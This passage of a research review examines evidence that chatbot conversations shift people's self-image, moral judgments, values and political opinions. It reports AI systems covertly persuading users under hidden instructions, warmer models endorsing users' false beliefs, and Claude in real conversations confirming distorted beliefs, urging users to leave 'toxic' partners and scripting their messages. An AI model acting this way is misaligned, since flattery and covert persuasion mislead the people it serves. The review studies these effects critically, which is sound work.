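The philosophical case has weaknesses. Osler herself accepts that people rely on templates from their culture to tell any story about themselves, with or without a chatbot. Schiller and colleagues recall a king in Plato's *Phaedrus* who objects that writing will make people dependent on reminders, a worry that now seems quaint. The argument also doesn't establish how often people adopt a chatbot's version of their lives, or how long they keep it.

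Outside help can also make a person's story about themselves more accurate. Osler discusses Anna Bortolan's suggestion that digital records could support people with depression. A woman who feels she has always been miserable could look at her mood tracker and see that earlier episodes passed within a few weeks. Osler adds that such records could also hold back someone who was depressed for years and is now trying to think of herself as happy.

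### Taking on the chatbot's traits

When two people talk, their descriptions of their own personalities tend to become more alike. *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's self-descriptions also become more like the personality a chatbot shows. Denton and colleagues based their warning about a self-concept that drifts unnoticed on this experiment.

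Li and colleagues recruited 110 adults in the United States, of whom 92 completed the study. Each person rated how well 20 traits described them, on sliders from 0 to 100. They then chatted with GPT-4o, in its default personality, for five to 15 minutes. Half chose from a list of personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object, and half from impersonal ones, such as why cats are popular on the internet. Afterwards they rated themselves again. The researchers also had GPT-4o complete the same questionnaire 100 times and averaged its answers.

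The researchers measured alignment by adding up the gaps between a person's ratings and the model's across all 20 traits, before and after the chat. Among people who discussed personal topics, the average gap per trait shrank from about 20.9 points to 19.2. Among those who discussed impersonal topics, it shrank from 22.7 to 21.9, which was not a significant change. The difference between the two groups was significant. Of the 46 people in the personal group, 33 said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves.

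The people in the personal group also became slightly more alike. The average difference between any two of them fell from 26.6 points per trait to 25.3. This finding has the widest implications, because so many people talk to the same few models. But its statistical support is weaker than it looks, since the test treated 1,035 pairs as independent when they all came from the same 46 people.

These changes are small. Across all participants, ratings moved up or down by about 7.8 points per trait between the two questionnaires, while the net movement towards GPT-4o was about 1.3 points. Much of the change therefore had nothing to do with becoming more like the model.

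It's also unclear whether the model's personality caused the alignment. Li and colleagues randomised the topic, but everyone talked to the same model with the same personality. If GPT-4o rated itself highly on pleasant traits, as a chatbot trained to be agreeable probably would, anything that made people feel better about themselves would have moved their ratings closer to its own. Describing a dream life for nine minutes might do that. Giving some people a gloomy or reserved model would help settle the question, and Li and colleagues suggest varying the personality in future work.

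People who had longer chats moved further towards the model, and people who moved further enjoyed their chats more. But participants could stop whenever they liked after the minimum, so both findings are correlations. Some people may have talked for longer because they were enjoying the chat.

Denton and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence about sustained engagement, but it did not test that. The conversations averaged nine minutes, and the researchers did not follow up with participants. Li and colleagues describe the shifts as short-term, though they think the shifts could persist and accumulate, as studies of human conversation suggest. Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026), in *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks*, argue that habits people form with language models also spread to their dealings with other people. If they are right, chatbots could influence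 people who never use them.

People may also resist changes to their sense of self. According to self-verification theory, which *Rewriting the Self* uses to interpret its findings, people want others to see them as they see themselves, because this keeps their sense of self coherent. A shy woman may feel uneasy if a chatbot treats her as outgoing, and may correct it or stop using it. If the theory is right, people are unlikely to drift easily towards a stranger's traits, but an assistant that confirms what they already think of themselves is likely to appeal to them.

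### Less practice at wanting things

Most people find out what they want by making choices and seeing how they feel afterwards. The trainee nurse from the earlier example might accept an extra shift, resent it all weekend, and learn that she values her free weekends. If she asks an assistant what to do each time and follows its advice, she still experiences the result but may learn less from it, because she never weighed the choice herself. She then knows less about what she wants when the next choice comes, which gives her a reason to ask again.

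Lennart Luettgau and colleagues found that about three quarters of people who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes later said they had followed its advice. This does not mean they lost the ability to do without it.

Assistants that act on their own could remove the choice altogether. Gabriel and colleagues wrote that an assistant should act within its user's expectations and avoid surprising them. Schiller and colleagues see a problem with this requirement, because an assistant that anticipates what people would do takes over part of the process by which their habits adapt. Suppose the nurse's AI assistant declines Thursday invitations because she usually declines them. It has predicted her correctly every time, but she no longer sees an invitation she might have accepted.

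People are not always worse off for making fewer decisions. Schiller and colleagues acknowledge that attention is limited and that skipping small steps could remove distractions. A woman who no longer has to plan her meals may spend the time thinking about whether to have children. The harm depends on whether the decisions people hand over are ones that would have taught them something about themselves.

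Some evidence suggests that skills decline when people stop using them. Denton and colleagues describe a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI first raised productivity and then gradually eroded expertise. They also cite work by Grace Liu and colleagues (2026), who report that AI assistance makes people less persistent and hurts their performance when they work alone. These studies concern tasks that someone else can grade. Nobody else can grade how well a person works out whether she wants to be a nurse, and that ability may not weaken in the same way. She also can't hand the question over to an assistant completely, since she will still feel bored or happy at work whatever it recommends.

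### Trials that last for days or weeks

Longer trials can show whether brief effects accumulate. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, followed 992 people who talked to a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The model drew on summaries of earlier conversations for one group and on a long questionnaire that participants had completed beforehand for another. It had no personal information about the rest.

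Personalisation did not affect how close people felt to the model, or their confidence that they could cope with what they faced (general self-efficacy). In a task to find new uses for a household object, people with a personalised model accepted no more of its impossible suggestions than people with the ordinary model. After the first session, they were less inclined than the other group to take the model's advice, perhaps because they found it presumptuous for an unfamiliar model to know so much about them.

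By the end of the five days, people in every group also felt closer to the model, thought it more competent and useful, and were more willing to follow its advice. They found it more acceptable for people to seek friendship from chatbots or tell them intimate things. But every participant talked to an AI, so there was no comparison group without one. Some of the change may have come from getting used to the study or from thinking about relationships every day.

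Using a model may make people less willing to seek advice from others who might contradict them. After the five days, people with the ordinary model and people whose model remembered earlier conversations were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice than before. People whose model used the questionnaire did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model drawing on a file of facts feels more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a human adviser. If this guess is right, how developers personalise a model could matter more than how much they personalise it.

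A month-long trial is another reason not to assume that design features have large effects. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The first version of their paper, in March 2025, reported some differences between these conditions. The revised version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the AI or problematic use.

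People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, whichever condition they were in. The researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so this correlation can't show that heavy use made people lonely. Loneliness may lead people to use a chatbot more, or a bad month may increase both loneliness and time online. The correlation is still compatible with harm and worth investigating.

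Neither trial measured identity, values or life stories, and neither compared using AI with not using it. Their null results therefore apply to particular features, such as memory or a friendly voice. Four weeks is also short compared with the student's two years. Still, five days of personalisation had no measurable effect on people's confidence in coping, which is some evidence against the idea that it quickly changes their sense of self.

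### Trying out a different self

Many people use chatbots to explore who they are, and some of them seem to benefit. In *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) analysed 22,374 discussions from the main Reddit forum for Character.AI, a service where users create characters and talk to them. The discussions were posted between October 2022 and March 2025, and a language model helped sort the themes.

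Users came for company and to immerse themselves in fictional worlds, among other reasons. They adjusted the characters and adopted personas of their own. Ma and colleagues call the service a "socio-emotional sandbox", a place to try out social roles and express feelings without another person judging them. A man who has never stood up to his father could practise doing so with a character, find that he is braver than he thought, and delete the conversation. The same forum posts also describe emotional attachment and embarrassment.

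This evidence has limits similar to those of the evidence for harm. Ma and colleagues collected the forum's top-ranking posts, which may be unusually funny, dramatic or popular. They also use "identity" interchangeably with "character" or "persona", so their study describes the roles people play. They didn't measure whether playing those roles changed anyone's lasting sense of self, and a person can play a role for months without taking on its traits.

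Researchers made similar observations about earlier technology. The review *AI-Mediated Self* describes Sherry Turkle's finding that people in early online communities experimented with different sides of themselves. It also describes how others explored gender through characters in the virtual world Second Life. Studies of self-tracking devices, which were supposed to show people their true selves, often found that users felt anxious and self-critical instead.

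Chatbots can also help people prepare to talk with other people. Denton and colleagues report that practising a difficult conversation with an AI can make someone more confident when they have it with a person. In *From Content to Strategy*, one participant had learned new ways of communicating from AI and could now handle similar situations alone. In these cases people gained practice instead of losing it, which suggests that whether they later try such conversations themselves may matter more than whether they asked for help.

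Other tools aim to change how people see themselves, with their consent. In 2024 Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues let people talk to a simulation of themselves at sixty. After a short conversation, participants felt less anxious and more connected to their future selves. *Rewriting the Self* found that people valued AI suggestions about their negative thoughts when the suggestions fitted their values and felt attainable. It interprets this partly through Carl Rogers's idea that people do better when their current self is close to the self they want to be. It also notes that a suggestion can feel like someone else's words and leave a person more estranged from themselves.

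The music student could have used his assistant in this way. He might have asked it to act as an audition panel, or to make the strongest case it could for a life in music, then tried that case on his teacher. The assistant would still have influenced him, but he would have chosen the exercise and taken the result to someone who had heard him play.

*AI-Mediated Self* reviews papers on systems ranging from simple rule-based chatbots to art installations. It places the relationships they describe on a scale from "separated", where a person treats AI as something apart, to "merged", where the person and the AI are hard to tell apart. The review maps the ideas in the field well, but it covers only selected human-computer interaction conferences and journals, and its search ended in July 2025, so it predates most of the experiments on agreement and traits. Counting its papers for and against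 harm would not show how common harm is.

### The "dials of belief"

The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues have proposed in the journal *AI & Society* that a chatbot's memory, warmth and agreement work as "dials of belief". On this view, a chatbot that remembers a user's ideas, responds to them affectionately and rarely disputes them would strengthen those ideas more than one that does these things less. The proposal combines several of the mechanisms above, but it is a set of hypotheses, and the evidence for each of the three features differs.

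The evidence is strongest for agreement, based on the experiments on quarrels and self-ratings. The evidence for memory is mixed. In *Tailored to you*, memory did not make people feel closer to the model, but in an exploratory analysis, the amount people revealed about themselves rose faster if the model remembered them than if it did not. A model that knows more about someone has more material for telling their story back to them, but the study did not test whether it would change the story.

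In 2025, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues trained five language models to be warmer and found that the warmer versions were more likely to endorse users' false beliefs, especially when users sounded sad. If that holds for current systems, making an AI companion kinder to people on bad days may also make it more likely to agree with what they think of themselves on those days.

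## Do conversations with AI change values and worldview, and does it last?

The music student's new interest in pay is a change in his values, but it would hardly matter if it faded within a few days. Two experiments from 2026 tested how long roughly similar changes last, and their results seem to conflict. In one, five-minute chats with a persuasive chatbot changed people's moral judgments, and the judgments had not reverted two weeks later. In the other, a conversation of up to ten minutes with a neutral chatbot changed people's priorities, but the change had almost vanished by the end of their next task.

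### Pushing moral judgments up and down

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports an experiment on moral judgments by Yue Teng and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong. They showed 53 young adults eight short scenes, including a manager who promotes his relative despite her poor performance and a teacher who hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. Participants rated each scene from 1 (not at all immoral) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the scene again. For four of the scenes, the chatbot discussed the scene and tried to change the rating, and for the other four it made small talk about subjects such as cats and dogs.

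The persuasive chatbot's instructions depended on the participant's first rating of a scene. If the rating was above 5, the chatbot brought up mitigating points, such as the pressure the wrongdoer was under. If it was below 5, the chatbot asked about foreseeable harm and neglected alternatives. If it was exactly 5, the chatbot chose a direction at random. The instructions also barred it from revealing which way it was pushing. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the same scenes again.

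| Average immorality rating | Before the chat | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes pushed towards leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Scenes pushed towards strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Scenes followed by small talk | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

These averages cover the 26 returning participants who had at least one scene pushed in each direction. The other 21 had no scenes pushed towards strictness. Among all 47, ratings for scenes pushed towards leniency fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81.

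### Would the ratings have changed anyway?

A woman who usually rates favouring a relative at about 6 won't say 6 every time. If she happens to say 8 on the first day, her next answer will probably be lower, whatever she does in between. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It is a particular problem here because the chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, as chance would tend to do anyway.

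The average rating in the small-talk scenes hardly changed, but that alone doesn't settle the matter. Falls among ratings that started high and rises among those that started low could have cancelled out.

Teng and colleagues checked for this problem in their supplement by splitting the small-talk scenes by first rating. Right after the chats, the ratings that the chatbot pushed had changed significantly, but the small-talk ratings had not, whether they started high or low. So the chatbot probably influenced people at the time, although the evidence is weaker for leniency (p = 0.045) than for strictness (p = 0.008).

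Over the next two weeks, the high small-talk ratings fell significantly without any persuasion (p = 0.005), while the ratings pushed towards leniency stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But the unpushed ratings were also moving closer to the pushed ones, so the chatbot may partly have brought forward a fall that would have happened anyway. Comparing the whole change, from the first rating to the two-week rating, in pushed and unpushed scenes that started at similar levels would test this, but Teng and colleagues do not report that comparison.

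Their overall index of persuasion has a related flaw. In pushed scenes, a change in the intended direction counts as positive, while in small-talk scenes any rise counts as positive and any fall as negative. Suppose one rating falls from 8 to 6 and another rises from 4 to 5. In small-talk scenes, these changes score −25% and +25% and average zero. In pushed scenes, they score +25% each if both are in the intended direction. After two weeks the index was higher for the persuasive chatbot (0.158, against 0.030 for small talk, p = 0.043), but regression to the mean alone would produce a difference in that direction.

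No participants discussed the moral scenes with a chatbot that wasn't trying to persuade them, so reflection alone might explain the change in their ratings. Someone who spent five minutes thinking about why a manager might promote his relative could soften a harsh first verdict without being persuaded. The researchers could have accounted for both this and regression to the mean by having the chatbot argue in a random direction for every scene, not only for those rated exactly 5.

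The abstract also claims, with little support, that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks. The differences between the second and third ratings were far from significant in either direction (p > 0.999 for both). The paper also reports its largest effect size as 2.069 in the abstract but 2.269 in the main text.

Despite the title, the experiment measured judgments of particular scenes rather than general values. The follow-up used the same scenes, so we can't tell whether people who became harsher about the manager also became harsher about favouritism elsewhere. Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. On the overall index, the persuasive chatbot's effect on punishment had disappeared after two weeks, though punishment ratings rose for scenes where the chatbot had pushed people towards strictness. Teng and colleagues point out that the chatbot was instructed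 to target only judgments of immorality, which are separate from judgments about punishment. That explanation is reasonable, but it is also a reason to limit claims about the effect to judgments of immorality in these scenes.

They also conclude that people did not notice the persuasion. They base this on participants liking the two chatbots about equally and finding them about equally convincing, which is indirect evidence because a person can notice persuasion and not mind it.

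A chatbot can probably shift a person's moral judgment within five minutes, but whether the shift lasts two weeks is much less certain than the headline figures suggest.

### A neutral partner and a brief shift

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured values more directly and did not assign the AI a position to argue. They recruited 200 adults in the United States and gave each three real dilemmas from people seeking advice online, in which someone's own interests conflicted with their ties to other people. In one, an eighteen-year-old wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation. The other two were about a better-paid job in another city and a young man leaving a home where he did most of the caring for a younger sibling.

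After each dilemma, participants wrote some advice and completed a third of the longer, revised Portrait Values Questionnaire. Nobody used AI for the first or last dilemma. For the middle one, 150 people talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to act as a "thinking partner" and never recommend a course of action. The other 50 read a fixed, AI-written summary of the considerations.

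The main score compares personal values with social ones:

personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

Self-enhancement covers values such as achievement and power, conservation covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence covers concern for others. The score weights each group of values by its number of questionnaire items. The researchers first subtracted each person's average answer, so that someone who rates everything highly doesn't appear to have stronger priorities than anyone else. A score of zero means equal weight on personal and social values.

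All four groups began slightly on the social side. After the middle dilemma, people who had talked to a model had moved 0.31 to 0.43 points further towards the personal side than people who had read the summary, which are small to medium effects (d = 0.37 to 0.51). After the last dilemma, the differences were between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was significant. The final task took only about six minutes.

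Most of the shift came from people rating self-enhancement higher, and they did not report caring much less about others. How favourably they rated the model did not predict how much their values shifted, so a developer who looked only at satisfaction scores would probably have missed the effect.

This experiment has a better comparison group than the one on moral scenes, because everyone worked through the same dilemmas and read AI-written text. But the conversations took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so some of the shift may have come from spending longer on the problem. The shift also faded less than the closing gap between the groups suggests. Between the last two questionnaires, people who had talked to a model moved back by 0.20 to 0.27 points, but the gap closed partly because those who had read the summary moved 0.11 points towards the personal side. With 50 people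 in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small lasting difference.

Rahman and colleagues suggest that the three models moved people in the same direction because they all reflect the priorities of rich Western societies. This explanation fits the survey evidence about models' leanings, but the experiment did not test it. All the participants were American, and the dilemmas were strangers' rather than their own. The student was asking about his own life, so he had more to lose but also more reason to resist persuasion.

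### Why one change might outlast another

Rahman and colleagues explain their result by distinguishing a person's underlying ranking of values, which usually changes over years, from the values that are active during a particular judgment. Talking about a promotion brings achievement to mind, so the person gives achievement more weight than usual until they turn to something else.

Targeted persuasion can give participants more to remember. A participant who hears that the manager's favouritism will demoralise his staff can recall that argument when she sees the same scene again. She may also remember her last answer. Neither would help her much with a new dilemma, and Rahman and colleagues used a new one each time. The two experiments therefore differed in what they tested later as well as in how hard the AI pushed. To find out which kind of influence lasts longer, researchers would need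 to test both in one experiment with the same follow-up questions.

There is some evidence that direct attempts to change people's values can have lasting effects. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments that found small to medium shifts in people's reported priorities, and a 30-minute exercise whose effects were still detectable after four weeks. Some researchers in these experiments asked people to analyse their reasons for holding a particular value, and others made them dissatisfied with their current priorities. The student's assistant did nothing so direct, which is a reason to expect any one of its replies to have a short-lived effect on his values.

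A short-lived effect can still matter if it coincides with a decision. Suppose talking to his assistant makes the student give more weight to pay for twenty minutes, and he accepts the bank internship in that time. He may care about music as much as ever by dinner, but he will still spend the summer at the bank. If he consults the assistant before every important choice, the shift will recur each time. This could alter the course of his life without any lasting change in his values, though several years at a bank might well change them afterwards.

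### Opinions that change while writing

A writing assistant can influence people without discussing anything with them. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that Bengio and colleagues summarise, in which people wrote about social media with AI suggestions. When a writer in one of the two AI groups paused for three-quarters of a second, the program requested a continuation from GPT-3, and hidden instructions specified which side to favour. Writers could accept the suggestion word by word or ignore it.

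Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that a biased assistant shifted people's opinions and made them twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it. Jakesch and colleagues, who ran the experiment, call this "latent persuasion" because the assistant influences people by making some views easier to express than others. They used a strong bias to find out what was possible, and they measured people's opinions only once, so the experiment can't show how long the shift lasts.

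*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments with 2,582 people in which Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested the idea again. In the first, participants wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some had an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured testing, some read a list of the same arguments before writing, and some had no help. Compared with no help, the assistant moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and its effect was stronger than the list's. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of its suggestions.

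The researchers improved the second experiment by asking people for their opinions weeks before they wrote anything, which showed how far those who used the assistant had moved from their own starting points. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. As mentioned earlier, opinions moved towards the assistant's side despite a warning, and an explanation afterwards did not reduce the shift either. Most participants thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, calls this "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

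Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the mechanism. People may have adjusted their opinions to fit what they had written, or inferred their opinions from it. The assistant's arguments may also have come to mind more easily when they took the survey. In that case, the effect could fade much as the shift in priorities did. But someone who has posted an opinion under her own name may feel that she has to stand by it.

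*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a process much like what happened to the music student. Writers accepted only the assistant's suggestions they agreed with, but its suggestions had already determined which ideas they considered. The study was not strictly causal, and its assistant was openly opinionated, so a more neutral one might have less influence. Still, the study helps explain how people can lose some control over their opinions while rejecting every suggestion they think is wrong.

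These experiments measured opinions on public issues, and only over the short term.

### Political opinions after ten months

The longest follow-ups concern political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue with adults in the United Kingdom about political issues. They measured how much participants agreed with statements about those issues before and after the conversation, and compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. One month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on agreement remained.

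Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed up with participants after a much longer gap in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, then discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader. The human persuaders included world champion debaters and professional canvassers. In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people gave new ratings five to ten months after their conversations.

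In the conversations the researchers could follow up, AI initially moved opinions by 12.9 points more than a non-political chat, and 1.9 points of that effect remained at follow-up. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Teng and colleagues had speculated that AI's influence may last longer than ordinary social influence, but they had no human persuaders to compare it with. These figures give the idea a little support, since the share of AI's effect that remained was at least as large as the share that remained for the human persuaders.

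The loss seems to slow down over time. If opinion shifts kept shrinking by 60% a month, roughly as they did in the first month after the GPT-4o conversations, only about 0.01% of the original shift would be left after ten months. In the 2026 experiment, about 14% was left, and most participants had waited about that long. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and issues, but it suggests that most of a change fades fairly quickly and a small part lasts much longer.

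The effect on behaviour lasted less well. In another part of the 2026 experiment, people who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 about Save the Children donated about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had an unrelated conversation. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave them another chance to donate and detected no effect.

Other experiments also found that little remained after a single conversation. OpenAI tested spoken conversations about hypothetical party preferences with people in American states, and its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports an effect of 0.8% one week later. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats spent five minutes discussing how Republicans think about environmental policy with a chatbot, while others talked to it about cats and dogs. A week later, the first group still felt slightly warmer towards Republicans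 (d = 0.15). This lasting effect was strongest among the most extreme partisans, whom one would not expect to be the easiest to influence.

Warmth towards opponents is an attitude to a group, and agreement with a policy is an opinion on a single issue. Either could change while the person's broad goals stay the same.

In the 2026 experiment, conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, but inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were largely unable to tell which were accurate. So when an opinion lasts for ten months, we can't assume it lasted because there were good reasons for it.

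### Conspiracy beliefs and the nearest thing to a worldview

Conspiracy beliefs seem to stay changed for longer than political opinions do. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory, using evidence that addressed each person's reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction had not shrunk two months later. Participants also believed less in conspiracy theories that the AI had not discussed.

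A conspiracy theory is a belief about a matter of fact, so a person can give one up without changing her values. The effect on belief in other conspiracy theories is more relevant to self-actualisation harm, because someone who sees conspiracies everywhere has a general picture of how the world works. If arguing about one theory weakens belief in several others, that picture may have changed a little.

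The original procedure makes the size of the effect harder to interpret, because people explained their evidence and then rated an AI-written restatement of their account. A lower rating afterwards might mean that someone had dropped a piece of evidence but kept the theory. *Just the Facts* (2026), which repeats the dialogues, therefore includes a version in which the restatement leaves out the evidence. Its control group talks to the AI about an unrelated topic. This guards better against regression to the mean than the small talk in the experiment on moral scenes, because the AI always argues against the belief in the persuaded group. Random assignment should then leave both groups with the same tendency to drift, so any extra fall in the persuaded group is an effect of the dialogue.

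*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tests whether conversations with AI can reduce belief in theories that are still forming, using the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the assassination of activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Some participants discussed the event with an AI model that tried to reduce their suspicions, while others read a list of the known facts or had an unrelated conversation. One to two months later, during another crisis, the researchers asked participants about other conspiracy theories. This is a better test of worldview change than asking about the original theory again, because nobody had yet argued with the participants about the new event.

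It's not clear why these beliefs stay changed when political opinions mostly drift back. One possible reason is that a fact that rebuts someone's main piece of evidence continues to rebut it, while friends and news reports keep renewing their political opinions. The experiments also differ in that Costello and colleagues' participants picked a theory they already cared about and had thought about, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues chose the policies in advance.

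The dialogues moved people towards the truth, so they are hardly examples of harm. But the 2026 study of political persuasion cites research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. We also can't tell from a two-month experiment what would happen to a person who spent two years with a system that encouraged her suspicions.

### From single opinions to a worldview

None of these experiments followed a whole worldview, and the only one that measured broad value priorities had the shortest interval between its tests.

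| Experiment | What it measured | Latest measurement | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgments of eight scenes | About two weeks | A shift, part of which may be regression to the mean |
| Rahman and colleagues | Value priorities | One task later | Almost nothing |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Opinion on social media | Same session | No later test |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Opinions on public issues | Short term | No later test |
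| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Political opinions | One month | 36% to 42% of the effect |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Political opinions | Five to ten months | About 14% of the effect |
| Costello and colleagues | Belief in a conspiracy theory | Two months | All of the effect |

The total effect of repeated conversations depends on how much of each shift lasts, so it can't be estimated by simply multiplying one of these results by the number of conversations a person has in a year. Suppose an assistant pushes someone's outlook one point in the same direction every week, and a fixed share r of the total shift survives until the next conversation. The total shift then grows towards a limit of 1/(1 − r) points, however many years the conversations go on. That limit is two points if half the shift survives each week, and 50 points if 98% survives.

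The answer therefore depends almost entirely on r, and the experiments suggest very different values for it. Hardly any influence will build up if outlooks behave like the priorities that faded within one task, but nearly all of it will if they behave like belief in a conspiracy theory. The calculation also assumes that every push has the same strength and direction, and that nobody argues back. But a person may tire of hearing about salaries, or talk to a friend who thinks money is a poor reason to choose a career.

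A worldview may also respond differently from the single opinions that researchers usually measure. Somebody who believes that most people can't be trusted has probably connected that belief to memories, friendships and habits, which help keep it in place. This could make the belief harder to change than an opinion on fracking. But if an influence weakened several of those supports, other beliefs might change too, and the effect on unrelated conspiracy theories is a hint of this. We can't tell from the experiments which is more likely.

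Nor does the rapid fading of one conversation show that years of use are harmless. The participants went back to their ordinary lives after a few minutes or an hour, whereas the music student returned to the same assistant several times a week. Over two years he also chose his modules, his internship and much of his company, and each of those could have changed what he valued without any further help from the assistant. (For how researchers could separate these influences, see "How could slow change be detected?".)

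## What has been seen in real conversations?

Most of the experiments on values and opinions lasted a few minutes, and researchers chose the topic. People who use a chatbot by choice talk to it about their marriages, illnesses and enemies, sometimes for hundreds of messages. *Who's in Charge?*, which Mrinank Sharma and colleagues released in January 2026, covers a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations with Claude on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and one of his three co-authors worked at Anthropic, so the company was partly examining its own product. Outsiders could hardly have done the study, because they have no access to the conversations.

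### Beliefs, value judgments and actions

Sharma and colleagues study what they call *situational disempowerment*. People are disempowered to the extent that they hold inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgments that do not reflect their own values, or act in ways that do not fit those values.

In one of their examples, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead her to believe that the forest is only scrubland. It might instead press her into ranking jobs above wildlife, which is not how she really ranks them. Or she might be short of time, ask it to write her public comment, and submit one that misstates her position.

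A transcript seldom shows what a person's values are, so the researchers mostly measured *potential*, meaning conditions in which one of these distortions could happen. They compare this to a doctor who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness, but who harms the patient only by misusing that power. They counted a distortion as *actual* only if the conversation contained signs of it, such as a user regretting a message or acting on a false belief.

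The scales for potential measure different things. For beliefs, the rating depends mainly on the AI's replies, and the severe level covers confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information. For value judgments and actions, it depends largely on how much the user leaves to the AI to decide. A man who asks Claude to settle every moral question he faces could therefore be rated "severe" even if he would have reached the same answers alone.

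### How the rating worked

To protect privacy, the researchers had models read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded those with little bearing on the subject, such as purely technical work, and those where the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each from "none" to "severe" for the three kinds of potential. It also rated four circumstances that might raise the risk: treating the AI as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability. If any potential was at least moderate, Opus checked for signs of actual distortion. Finally, models summarised groups of similar conversations so that the researchers could learn what people had discussed.

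To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations by hand. Opus gave the same rating as that person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every answer except "severe".

Accuracy is especially important when the events being counted are rare. If Opus wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, and 50 conversations are far too few to rule this out. The first filter also missed cases. In a separate test, it discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full ratings would have placed at moderate or severe potential. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

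### What the ratings found

| | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None detected |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

In a sample of this size, 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations, 0.048% about 720, and 0.018% about 270. Dividing one column by the other doesn't give the share of potential cases that became actual distortion, because the search for actual distortion also included conversations with only moderate potential. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted belief. The rate may well differ for other companies' models and users.

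About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with about 5% of those on health or on society and culture, and less than 1% of those on software development. The overall rates are low partly because software development made up about 40% of all Claude use.

Finding no distorted value judgments is weak evidence that none occurred. A case counted only if the user took a value from the AI and then disowned it, and the default rating was "unknown". The researchers also found no clear examples to test this part of the rating on. They think their figures for actual distortion are probably too low in general, because someone who regrets following advice has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

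When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with them and seldom invented facts outright. The beliefs were most often about what someone else thought or felt, but users' beliefs about their own identity and abilities were also common. Users typically asked for a verdict, accepted it and built on it. In one group of conversations, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave. In another, Claude wrote romantic messages for users over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, choosing the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending. Conversations that distorted beliefs tended to escalate, while those in which Claude gave moral verdicts or wrote scripts mostly stayed at the same level.

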